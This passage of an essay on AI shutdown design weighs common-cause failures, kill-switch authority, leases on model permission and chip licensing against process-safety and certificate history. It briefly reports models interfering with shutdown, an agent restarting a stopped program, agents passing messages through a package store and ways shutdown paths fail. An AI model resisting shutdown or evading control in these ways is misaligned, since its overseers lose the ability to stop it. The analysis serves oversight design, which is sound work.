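To test the technical stop, a developer could briefly shut off a small group of customers. Process engineers run a similar test on valves that they can't close without halting production. In a partial stroke test, as Rausand and Lundteigen describe it, engineers move the valve perhaps 15 or 20% of the way. That should show whether it is stuck, without disturbing the plant.

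Suppose monthly partial tests reveal 60% of hidden faults and a yearly full test reveals the rest. With the earlier λ of 0.02, the PFD falls from 0.01 to 0.0045. The company could instead keep the PFD at 0.01 and run the full test only about every 28 months. Rausand and Lundteigen recognise both improving safety and cutting costs as reasons for adopting partial tests. A regulator that accepts partial tests should find out which reason the company has.

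Cutting off 1% of customers does not show whether the replacement model can handle requests from the other 99%, or whether a shutdown tool that works for 20 deployments will work for 2,000. Customers who volunteer for a test are also likely to be the best prepared, so a developer that tests only on them will probably overestimate how well a full shutdown would go.

Planned retirements fill some of that gap, because they remove a whole version from a host. A developer could use each one as a proof test by sending requests to the retired model in every region and through every route, to check whether any still get a response. Unlike in an emergency shutdown, though, customers get weeks of notice, most have presumably moved to another model by then, and nobody has to recognise a danger or decide quickly. Retirements are also too rare to provide 300 tests. Anthropic, for example, retired at least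 four models in 2026.

Only a real emergency tests detection, decision and action together in the conditions where a shutdown is needed. Such events are rare and expensive, so companies should record all of them, including alerts that staff dismissed. Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised boundary, which is close to asking how often a shutdown would be needed (the demand rate). His September letter lists the question as unanswered. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says he also asked Anthropic, which did not answer either.

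## How separate must the shutdown be from the model and from those who run it?

If one shutdown fails once in 100 demands, adding a second, equally reliable one rarely reduces failures to once in 10,000, because the two usually share something, such as a login system or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. When a single cause disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and they try to prevent it by keeping the safeguards separate.

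### Separating the shutdown from the controls

Most plants have a control system that runs the process, and under IEC 61511 engineers normally build the shutdown system separately from it. Because the two were separate at Buncefield, the high-level switch could still have closed the valves after the gauge stuck, if the testers had left it in working order.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives five reasons to keep the shutdown separate from the controls. A fault in the controls is less likely to disable the shutdown. Staff change the controls far more often than the shutdown, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the shutdown. The shutdown is also easier to assess and harder for an intruder to reach, and the owner needs less analysis overall to show that both systems are sound.

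In the strictest design, the shutdown has its own computers, network and programming tools, often from a different supplier. Less strict designs add a simple data link between the shutdown and the system it stops, put both on one network, or run both on the same computer. The association warns that cyber risks grow as the two systems become more integrated. It accepts the integrated designs, but wants their owners to compensate with separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers.

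For an AI model, physical separation would mean running the shutdown tool on separate machines that staff can reach over a separate network. Software separation would mean separate code and logins. A tool that only sends a stop command to the model's own serving software would not be separate enough, because that software may be what has gone wrong.

It also matters who has the authority to order a shutdown. When OpenAI staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, a second team with its own power to stop it would have been a separate safeguard. Another person on the same team is a much weaker safeguard, because they want the same results by the same deadline.

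Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of diversity (using different designs for the same job) or defence in depth (having several layers of protection) in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined. The usual remedy was to adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

### What a second shutdown is worth

Take the valve from the earlier calculations, with a λT of 0.02 and therefore a PFD of 0.01. Now add an identical valve to the same pipe, so that closing either one stops the flow. The shutdown fails only if both are broken, and at a time t after a test the chance of that is about (λt)². NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, averages this over the test interval:

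PFD of two independent channels ≈ (λT)²/3 ≈ 0.00013

The chance that both valves are broken at once is about 0.00013, a third higher than the 0.0001 you get by squaring 0.01. It is higher because staff test both valves on the same day, so each valve is most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. Testing them half an interval apart lowers the chance to about 0.00008.

To allow for common causes, engineers assume that a fraction β of each channel's faults disables every channel at once:

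PFD of two channels with shared faults ≈ βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3

If β is 10%, the shared faults contribute 0.001 and the independent ones 0.00011, for a total of about 0.0011.

| Channels, any one of which is enough | PFD with no shared faults | PFD with 10% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 |
| Three | 0.000002 | 0.0010 |

With 10% of faults shared, two channels fail about eight times as often as they would if their faults were independent, and a third channel hardly helps. The formula slightly overstates the PFD for three channels, since a shared cause may leave one of them working. A Norwegian correction for this, also in the NTNU notes, would lower the three-channel figure to about 0.0005. But reducing the shared faults from 10% to 2% would lower the PFD further, to about 0.0003, with only two channels.

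The 10% is only an illustration, and no AI company has published a β for its shutdown. A company can at least look for the causes of shared failures. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. A company can search for coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. The failures don't have to be simultaneous. Damp air in a room can ruin all its gas detectors, but at different times.

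### Two breakers at Salem

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor at Salem, New Jersey, failed twice in four days. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* describes both failures.

The protection system stopped the reactor by cutting the power that held up the control rods, which then dropped into the core. That power ran through two circuit breakers, one after the other, so opening either was enough to cut it.

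On February 22, while the reactor was starting up at 20% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, and neither did. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the level dropping, shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators focused on why the shutdown had been needed and missed the breaker failure. On February 25, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to intervene. The plant's owner recognised the first failure only on February 26, after rereading a computer printout, according to an NRC safety evaluation.

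In both breakers, a latch had jammed in the device that should have opened the breaker when the device lost voltage. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the jamming to wear from improper maintenance. The NRC had already warned plants about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. The manual shutdown worked because it also activated a second device, the shunt trip, which opened the same breakers in a different way.

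In the NRC analysis, the first such breaker normally has a 0.0015 chance of failing, but once it has failed, the second has a 0.19 chance of failing too. Both therefore fail about 3 out of every 10,000 times they are called on, more than 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

After Salem, the NRC ordered plants with this type of breaker to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. Plants also had to test each trip device independently, check equipment after maintenance, and have a programme for analysing unplanned shutdowns before restarting.

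The NRC followed in 1984 with a rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, for cases where something ordinary goes wrong at a plant and the reactor then fails to shut down. Every pressurised-water reactor, the type at Salem, must have diverse and independent equipment that starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. Reactors from two manufacturers also need a second system for dropping the control rods. The equipment has to be independent only from the sensor's output onward, so one faulty sensor could still give both systems a wrong reading.

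Westinghouse, which made the Salem reactor, was not one of those two manufacturers. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* explains that Westinghouse plants can generally release more pressure and so tolerate a failed shutdown better. An NRC task force had wanted a diverse system for Westinghouse reactors too, but at a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how that proposal fit a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. A badly run plant can neglect two different devices as easily as two identical ones, so diversity helps most when the causes of failure are specific to one design.

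The NRC review, published in 2003, found no complete failure of a reactor's automatic shutdown system since the rule. It also helped that automatic shutdowns became less frequent, falling from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years by the late 1990s. Estimates of the system's chance of failure still ranged widely, from about 2 in a million to 6 in 100,000, and the reviewers expected to need many more years of operation to narrow that range. AI models last only a year or two, so their developers will not have that much operating experience to draw on.

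### Malware in a safety system

The Salem breakers failed by accident, but safety systems can also be attacked. In 2017, attackers installed the TRITON malware in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved from the plant's ordinary computer network into the one that ran its machinery, and from there into the safety system. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the plant had not properly separated its safety network, and that the attackers had been in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety network.

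The malware gave the attackers control of the equipment that was supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. Several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware, and the plant went into its safe state. If the malware had been better written, the plant could have kept running normally with a safety system that no longer protected it. When the controllers began to fail, the support staff did not at first suspect an attack. Jeffries and colleagues note that the owner called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

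The FBI recommends that plants always put safety systems on isolated networks and use one-way connections for programs that need data from those systems. Plants can do this because the sensor, the logic and the valve are all on site. A developer's remote off switch can't be isolated this way because it has to accept commands from outside, though the deployer's own switch can be much more isolated.

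### What the safeguards around a model share

A second shutdown channel provides redundancy only if it can stop the same copy of the model as the first. Having several companies that can each stop a model does not guarantee this. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude Fable 5 on its own service and AWS stopped it on Bedrock. If AWS had failed to act, Anthropic's shutdown would not have stopped the copies on Bedrock.

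A host can stop a model by rejecting requests to it, and if the software that rejects them fails, the host can turn off the machines the model runs on. This also stops anything else running on them, but it doesn't depend on the model's software. Where Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's machines, different companies could control the two methods, since Microsoft could presumably cut the power if Anthropic couldn't block the requests. The deployer can also revoke the passwords and tokens that an agent uses to reach other systems.

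How much these paths add depends on what they share:

- **Login system.** If the payments company's staff use one login service for the agent's controls, the shutdown tool and the bank's website, an outage locks them out of all three. An emergency account that bypasses the service would help, as long as someone tests it.
- **Network.** The developer's warning, the deployer's alert and the order to stop may all travel over one internet connection. A phone line from another provider is a cheap alternative.
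- **Cloud.** A deployer may keep the agent and its shutdown tool in the same data centre. This matters less than it seems, because an outage there stops the agent too, but the bank will still send any transfers that the agent has queued.
- **Operator.** One engineer on call may be responsible for every path. If she is asleep, or thinks the alert is false, none of them works.
- **Monitoring model.** If the monitor is another copy of the agent's model, the instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice may fool both.

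Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, from its MuleSoft business, lets a deployer stop an agent without the developer's help. MuleSoft says that its control software enforces the stop, so an agent can't ignore it. That is the right principle, but the safeguard is narrower than its name suggests. MuleSoft's manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, says it works only on gateways that customers run themselves. It blocks an agent's access to a model only if an administrator has registered the agent and installed the control on that connection. Many companies would struggle to register all their agents. In a survey MuleSoft cites, fewer than half of 306 chief information security officers could identify every agent running in their company.

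For the payments agent, losing access to the bank would matter more than losing the model. The manual covers only access to models, but MuleSoft promises in its announcement that the switch also revokes an agent's tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on. A deployer should test whether the switch blocks the bank login too.

The product also has its own coupling factor, the digital token that both its detector and its block use to identify an agent. Sharing the token ensures that the switch stops the agent that a person reviews. But if two agents use one identity by mistake, the detector and the block will both confuse them.

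### When the model causes the demand and the failure

The fuel-tank calculation multiplies how often the shutdown is needed by how often it fails. That works only if demands and failures are unrelated, a reasonable assumption for a tank because overfilling doesn't make a valve seize.

A capable model can both create the need for a shutdown and prevent the shutdown from working. An agent that has started collecting passwords needs to be stopped, but one of those passwords may give it access to the shutdown tool. In laboratory experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. An agent whose task is to keep a service running may restart a program that an engineer has just stopped, even if the agent has no wish to survive.

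Even a few such cases can account for most of the PFD. Suppose two channels have a PFD of 0.0011 against ordinary faults, but in 1 demand out of 50, the model or an intruder tries to disable the shutdown and succeeds half the time. Those cases add 0.01, raising the overall PFD to about 0.011, ten times higher. Ordinary drills wouldn't reveal the problem because they don't include attempts to disable the shutdown.

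Tests with a real opponent are more informative than ordinary tests. Axios reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's ordinary testing had presumably missed. Axios also reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

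Until someone has an answer, it makes sense to keep the model away from the tool that shuts it down. Its agents should have no login that reaches the tool, and the model should not write or maintain the tool's code. Closing every route to the tool can be hard, as OpenAI found when its agents used a store of software packages as a message board.

### The switch as a target

Someone who stole a switch that can stop a model in 2,000 products could threaten to cut off hospitals and banks, or do it without warning. A mistake could also cut them off. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which one security company's faulty update brought down computers around the world, as a reminder that distributing updates is itself risky.

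The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the AI Kill Switch Act as policy inspired by science fiction. The article opens with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. This scenario is a weak argument against shutdown requirements, since a switch with separate logins is meant for that situation. The risk that someone misuses the switch is a more serious objection.

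A shutdown switch adds less risk when the developer can already stop the model. Anthropic can stop any model on its own service today, so an intruder with enough access to Anthropic's systems could too. A legal duty to keep that ability therefore adds little risk. A new remote switch inside a hospital or a Pentagon network would add more risk because it would create a way in where there was none.

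Splitting the authority makes theft harder. If a worldwide stop needs two people, a thief has to compromise both. But each extra signature makes a real shutdown more likely to fail. Suppose that each keyholder is unreachable one night in ten, independently of the others:

- With one keyholder, the stop fails 10% of the time.
- With two who must both agree, it fails 19% of the time.
- With three, any two of whom are enough, it fails about 3% of the time.

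The last arrangement is better than a single keyholder in both respects. Equipment behaves similarly. By the NTNU formulas, if one channel has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, requiring both of two channels to work doubles it to 0.02, while requiring any two of three reduces it to 0.0004 if they share no faults. The keyholders also need to be independent, so they can't be three colleagues who might all be unavailable at once, for example while attending the same conference.

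Developers can also make the switch less useful to a spy by letting it stop a model but not change it or read its users' data. Limiting how much the switch can stop at once further reduces the damage from misuse. MuleSoft lets staff use workplace chat programs such as Slack to stop anything from one request to a whole company account. That is convenient for stopping one misbehaving agent outside office hours, but a chat account can be compromised, so it seems a poor safeguard for a whole company. It would make sense to let one person stop one agent immediately, but to require two of three authorized people to approve anything that affects thousands of customers.

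Restarting needs protection too. In MuleSoft's product, an administrator can restore an agent in seconds, which is helpful after a false alarm, but an intruder with the administrator's account could also undo a genuine stop. Requiring a second person to approve the restart would make this harder, and the delay would rarely be dangerous.

### Who should hold the switch?

Each candidate can see and stop different things, and each has its own reasons to hesitate or to act too quickly.

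| Holder | Main advantage | What it usually cannot do | Reason for distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and may spot a pattern across many customers | Stop copies on other companies' machines; undo what an agent has queued | Loses income and reputation by stopping its own product |
| Host | Controls the machines, whatever state the model's software is in | Judge whether a customer's use is dangerous | Loses income too, and may compete with the developer |
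| Deployer | Can reach the agent's passwords and its unfinished tasks | See problems at other companies, or stop their copies | Halts its own business, and may itself be causing the harm |
| Government | Can compel companies that refuse | Stop anything directly, unless a company gives it access | May use the power for political ends |

The deployer is the best choice to control the shutdown for hazards like the queued payments, because nobody else can reach the bank. The developer should control the shutdown for faults in the model itself, at least for the copies it runs, and should have to warn everyone who runs other copies.

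A host makes a good backup to the developer for severe cases. It has its own staff and logins, so an intruder who took over Anthropic's systems would not automatically control AWS's. But Amazon hosts Claude, invests in Anthropic and develops competing models, so Anthropic might reasonably worry about Amazon's motives for shutting Claude down. A contract could specify when a host may act alone and require it to justify the decision afterwards.

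The government needs only the authority to order a shutdown, not a switch of its own, though the case for such a switch is strongest when a company refuses to stop. In June 2026, the government got Fable 5 switched off within hours by sending a letter. A switch in a government office would be a very attractive target, and would let officials act before a company's lawyers could ask for the legal basis. That legal check takes time, so it suits hazards that develop over days better than those that develop over minutes. For the faster hazards, the companies' own switches must work without waiting for an order.

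This division of labour breaks down in an isolated network, where the deployer is also the host and holds every switch.

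## Can a model be made to stop unless its permission is renewed?

If a stop order doesn't arrive because a network is down, a script omits a region or nobody at the customer's site answers the phone, the model keeps running. A lease, by contrast, is permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it. The developer stops a model by not renewing its lease, and any copy that receives no renewal shuts down.

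Process engineers have long built shutdowns like this. Typically, compressed air holds a valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air, the electricity or the signal fails. Salem's control rods followed the same rule, which engineers call "de-energise to trip". With this design, a broken cable causes an unnecessary shutdown rather than an accident. This design doesn't help if the power stays on, as it did when both of Salem's breakers jammed. A lease can fail in the same way if an automatic service keeps renewing it after the developer should have let it expire.

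### Why browsers accepted certificates they could not check

The web has tried both expiry and revocation on a very large scale. A website identifies itself with a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. A thief who copies the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The certificate authority that issued it can revoke it early, but that helps only if browsers receive the revocation.

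Browsers used to check whether a site's certificate had been revoked by contacting the authority that issued it when they connected to the site. In 2011 Adam Langley, an engineer working on Google's Chrome browser, wrote a small program that answered every check with an error. *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011) reports that Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6 gave no sign of a problem. Chrome on Windows showed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

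Browsers had decent reasons to accept a certificate when the check got no answer, which is known as soft-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, so the browser can't reach the authority's servers. If browsers had rejected every certificate they couldn't check (hard-fail), one authority's outage would have taken down many websites. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that this would have given attackers a good reason to cause such outages.

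But soft-fail gave web users almost no protection. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker normally has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then usually block the revocation check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An AI model that keeps running whenever it can't reach its developer would have the same flaw, because the people the developer wants to stop are the most likely to cut the connection.

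Chrome switched to pushing a list of important revocations to every browser through its update system. This works better as a stop order because an attacker has to block it continuously from the moment of revocation. However, the list was incomplete. Langley preferred certificates that last a few days and renew automatically. To revoke one, the certificate authority would "just stop renewing it", and nobody would notice if the authority went down for six hours.

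### Shorter and shorter certificates

The industry took more than a decade to move in that direction. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 in stages. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, five abstaining and none against, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voting yes. According to the ballot, revocation requires several parties to act and they don't always do so, whereas expiry dates are very reliable.

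The table combines the steps in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* with those in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* by Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority.

| From | Longest lifetime allowed | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| February 10, 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| February 16, 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
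| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt user has also been able to choose a 160-hour certificate. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) gives the unreliability of revocation as a reason for offering this option. The vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

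Let's Encrypt switched off its online revocation checks in August 2025, mainly for privacy. Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that each check revealed to the certificate authority which website somebody was visiting. A lease on a model can avoid this problem if the machine running it renews on a timer rather than whenever a user sends a request. The developer then learns that the machine is switched on, but not what anyone is doing with it.

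Browser certificates are good evidence that expiry works better than revocation when messages get lost. They are weaker evidence that expiry works against people who want to get around the check, because browser users want expired certificates to be rejected. The owner of a machine running a leased model may want the model to keep running after its lease expires, and having the machine makes the check easier to get around.

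### A model that stops after 30 minutes offline

Google already sells a version of Gemini that works much like a lease. It runs on the customer's premises, on a certified Dell server with eight Nvidia chips, and needs a constant internet connection to Google. According to Google Cloud, if the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until the connection returns. The supported model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far from Google's best.

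Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes the arrangement as a way to protect weights and prompts, not as a safety shutdown. Google could presumably stop a customer's copy by ending the connection, but it has published no test of this. The product shows that a half-hour lease on somebody else's hardware is practical, and that Google expects some customers to accept it.

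The connection carries remote attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of what it is running and a distant server checks it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent Nvidia system with an Intel processor:

1. The processor runs the model's software in a sealed virtual machine, whose memory the host's own operating system can't read or alter.
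2. The processor signs a measurement of that software, and the graphics chip (GPU), which does most of the model's computing, signs a report on itself.
3. A remote party checks both.
4. Only then does the GPU release the keys for an encrypted session.

A developer can also deliver the weights encrypted and send the key only to a machine that passes attestation. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) recounts a 2024 RAND recommendation that weights be readable only inside verified hardware. To turn this into a lease, the developer would have the verified software erase the key and the decrypted weights when a timer runs out without a renewal. The developer can trust the timer because attestation shows that the machine is running the software that contains it.

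*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) cautions that an attestation describes a system only at the moment of the check, and that finding the correct model in storage doesn't prove that a later answer came from it. Repeating the check at every renewal reduces this uncertainty.

Other researchers have tried to use less special hardware, or none. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a file format that encrypts each matrix of weights with its own key and can fetch the keys from a remote server. It requires only Python, so almost any customer could use it. But once ordinary software has decrypted the weights, an administrator of the machine can probably copy them, so the format would be a reasonable lease only for a customer who wants to comply.

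*LLA* (2025) scrambles a model's internal values so that it works properly only on a chip holding a secret key. This approach has a mixed record. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* reports that researchers used an earlier locked model's structure, weights and answers to queries to recover information about the key without reading it directly.

### Chips that need an operating licence

A more ambitious proposal would build the lease into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its software was up to date and, where required, it had a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS found that much of the necessary technology was already on sale, but not in a form that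 would withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close that gap.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that could be introduced more quickly, through an update to the built-in software of existing chips such as Nvidia's H100. A regulator signs a small licence file that names one chip and allows it a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, records the licence as used, counts down as it works, and halts at zero. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second.

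This scheme limits work rather than time, so it isn't quite a lease. An owner could save up unused licences and keep going long after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests making owners prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that makes licences harder to stockpile by tying each one to a random number the chip has just generated. The chip's allowance is also zero whenever it powers on, so it cannot work after a power cut until somebody authorises it again. Petrie would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential function such as routing data. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and a thief would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. Petrie chose expiring licences over an "off" signal because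 no signal can reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

A chip licence is poorly suited to shutting down one model. When it lapses, everything on the chip stops, including other companies' models, while a copy of the dangerous model on a chip that doesn't require a licence keeps running. Petrie leaves licences for particular model weights to future work. Some versions also don't guarantee a full stop. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip without a licence either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity, and a slower payments agent can still pay a fraudster.

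| Mechanism | What stops when permission lapses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on a customer's connected server | The model on that server | On sale |
| Attestation on Nvidia GPUs | Nothing by itself, but a developer can withhold keys from machines that fail | On sale, starting with the H100 |
| Encrypted weights with a remote key server (CryptoTensors) | Loading of the model | Research software |
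| Weights locked to a chip's secret key (LLA) | Useful answers from any chip without the key | Research design |
| Licence through a chip's built-in software (Petrie, 2024) | The whole chip | Design only |
| Security circuits throughout the chip (Petrie, 2025) | The whole chip | Design only |

There has also been at least one demonstration. CNAS (2024) reproduces a Wired report that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of a model.

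Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and classed on-chip metering, including Petrie's off-switches, as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four years. If work started now, most AI chips might have the feature between 2032 and the end of 2034.

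### How long should a lease last?

Suppose every copy of a model has a 24-hour lease and renews it just before it expires. When the developer stops granting renewals, the copies are at different points in their leases, so they stop after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. With a 15-minute lease, the average is seven and a half minutes.

Nobody sensible would renew at the last moment, because then even a brief outage of the renewal service would stop some copies. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing certificates about two thirds of the way through their lifetime. If a lease has length L and each copy renews after a fraction f of it, then a copy always has between (1 − f)L and L left, which gives:

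average time to stop = L(1 − f/2)

longest outage that stops nobody = L(1 − f)

If each permission lasts for a time L, any outage longer than L stops every copy. A deliberate stop can also take up to L, because a copy receives no renewal whether the developer has withdrawn permission or its servers have crashed.

| Lease | When it renews | Average time to stop | Longest time to stop | Longest outage that stops nobody |
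|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | At expiry | 12 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | After 16 hours | 16 hours | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| 15 minutes | At expiry | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | None |
| 15 minutes | After 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Almost continuously | About 30 minutes | 30 minutes | About 30 minutes |

Google's Gemini server behaves roughly like the last row, if its signals are frequent. Once the developer has decided the longest acceptable time for the model to stop, renewing permission as often as possible gives the most protection against outages, but makes the average stop slower.

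Renewal services do go down, sometimes on purpose. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that it stopped issuing certificates on May 8, 2026, after learning that some of the certificates it uses to sign others lacked a required field. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026) shows issuance stopping at 18:37 UTC and resuming by 21:03. That gap of 2 hours and 26 minutes is negligible for a 90-day certificate. It also wouldn't have affected a 24-hour lease that renews after 16 hours, but if the lease renewed only at expiry, about a tenth of copies would have stopped. A 15-minute lease would have caused a worldwide spurious trip, leaving every product that uses the model without it for more than two hours.

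A second, separate renewal service would make outages rarer, but it would give the developer two services to stop. If an engineer forgot one, copies of the model would keep renewing their permission through it.

The right lease length depends on the process safety time. In the payments example, the developer notices the problem at 8 p.m. and the bank pays at 6 a.m. With a 24-hour lease that renews after 16 hours, any one copy has only a one-in-eight chance of stopping within those ten hours. A 15-minute lease would stop the agent that evening, but the bank would still send the transfers. The deployer could apply the same principle to the transfers by having the bank hold each one unless somebody confirms it again before 6 a.m.

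A long lease makes more sense as a backstop to a stop order than as a replacement for one. In the example of 2,000 deployments, a stop order missed 20 on average. A 24-hour lease would stop those within a day, as long as they enforced it and nobody kept renewing it. That makes the expensive outages that come with a 15-minute lease harder to justify, except where a model must stop within minutes.

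Neither design helps if nobody decides to stop the model, because automatic renewal would keep it running. A developer could instead block renewals while a severe alert remains open, so that the model would eventually stop if nobody made a decision. This resembles OpenAI's new rule for its own evaluations and would carry the same risk of unnecessary stops.

### Copies that a lease does not reach

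A permission that expires unless renewed can stop only the copies of a model that enforce it. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* notes that revocation can cut off future keys and updates but can't recall weights already extracted. Open-weight models are the extreme case because there is no key to withhold.

Sealed hardware makes it harder, but not impossible, to extract a model's weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), current Nvidia chips control which programs can read the GPU's main memory, but they keep the weights there unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Researchers would like a sealed module that can only answer requests and never release its weights. This is still at the proposal stage, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists suggested projects for developing it, including a new kind of chip.

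Chips already in use are also hard to cover. Google's approach relies on confidential computing, a sealed mode that first appeared on GPUs with the H100, so older GPUs can't use it. Petrie's software licence could work on chips already sold, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie expects this would require a legal mandate or an incentive, such as easier approval for future purchases.

Isolated networks can't send a signal every few minutes. Staff could carry renewals in on a drive, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests for chip licences. If they visited monthly, the lease would have to last longer than a month. A lease that long would be useless in an emergency, but it would eventually stop a forgotten copy of the model. Petrie's newer design also has to send about ten kilobytes off-site with each request, and security officers may object to any outgoing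 data.

One disconnected product does follow the loss-of-power rule. In April 2026, Cirrascale, a cloud company, announced a Gemini server that can run with no connection to Google. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the model exists only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and that tampering disables the machine until it goes back to a supplier. This is the seller's description, taken from a repost of VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The design should make the weights much harder to steal, but the customer decides when to turn the power off.

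### Who would buy a chip that somebody else can switch off?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips and said that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it did, and in August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them. Reber argued that a permanent switch outside the owner's control would help hackers, and accepted remote-disabling features only where the user chooses them.

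Nvidia had Chinese sales to protect, but the security argument is sound. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) argues that control over licensed chips depends on the key that signs their licences. Someone who stole that key could license any chip, and someone who destroyed all its copies would permanently disable every chip. Petrie would require several parties to sign, keep backups in different places, and use different keys for different batches of chips.

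None of that would reassure a government that distrusts all the signatories. Like the Pentagon, it would fear supplier control, but its supplier would be foreign and the switch would stop every model on the chip. CNAS argues that licensing needs no secret monitoring or back doors, and that it could let the United States sell chips it would otherwise ban. A buyer with no other source might accept those terms, but one that can buy chips at home has a reason to do so even if they are slower, and those chips would be outside the licensing scheme.

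A lease on a single model burdens the customer much less. A company that buys Google's connected Gemini server knows about the 30-minute limit before it signs, and can run something else on other machines if Google stops responding.

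## What should a product do once its model is gone?

When a model stops, the product around it stays in whatever state it had reached. A half-written email is harmless, but a half-finished change to a hospital's database could be dangerous. Machine designers have a similar problem, because a heavy machine doesn't stop immediately when somebody cuts the power. A saw blade keeps spinning, and a crane may drop its load unless a brake catches it.

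### Three ways to stop a machine

An international standard for electrical machinery, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts at once, and the machine coasts to a halt.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the controls bring the machine to a halt, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a halt under control and leaves the power on.

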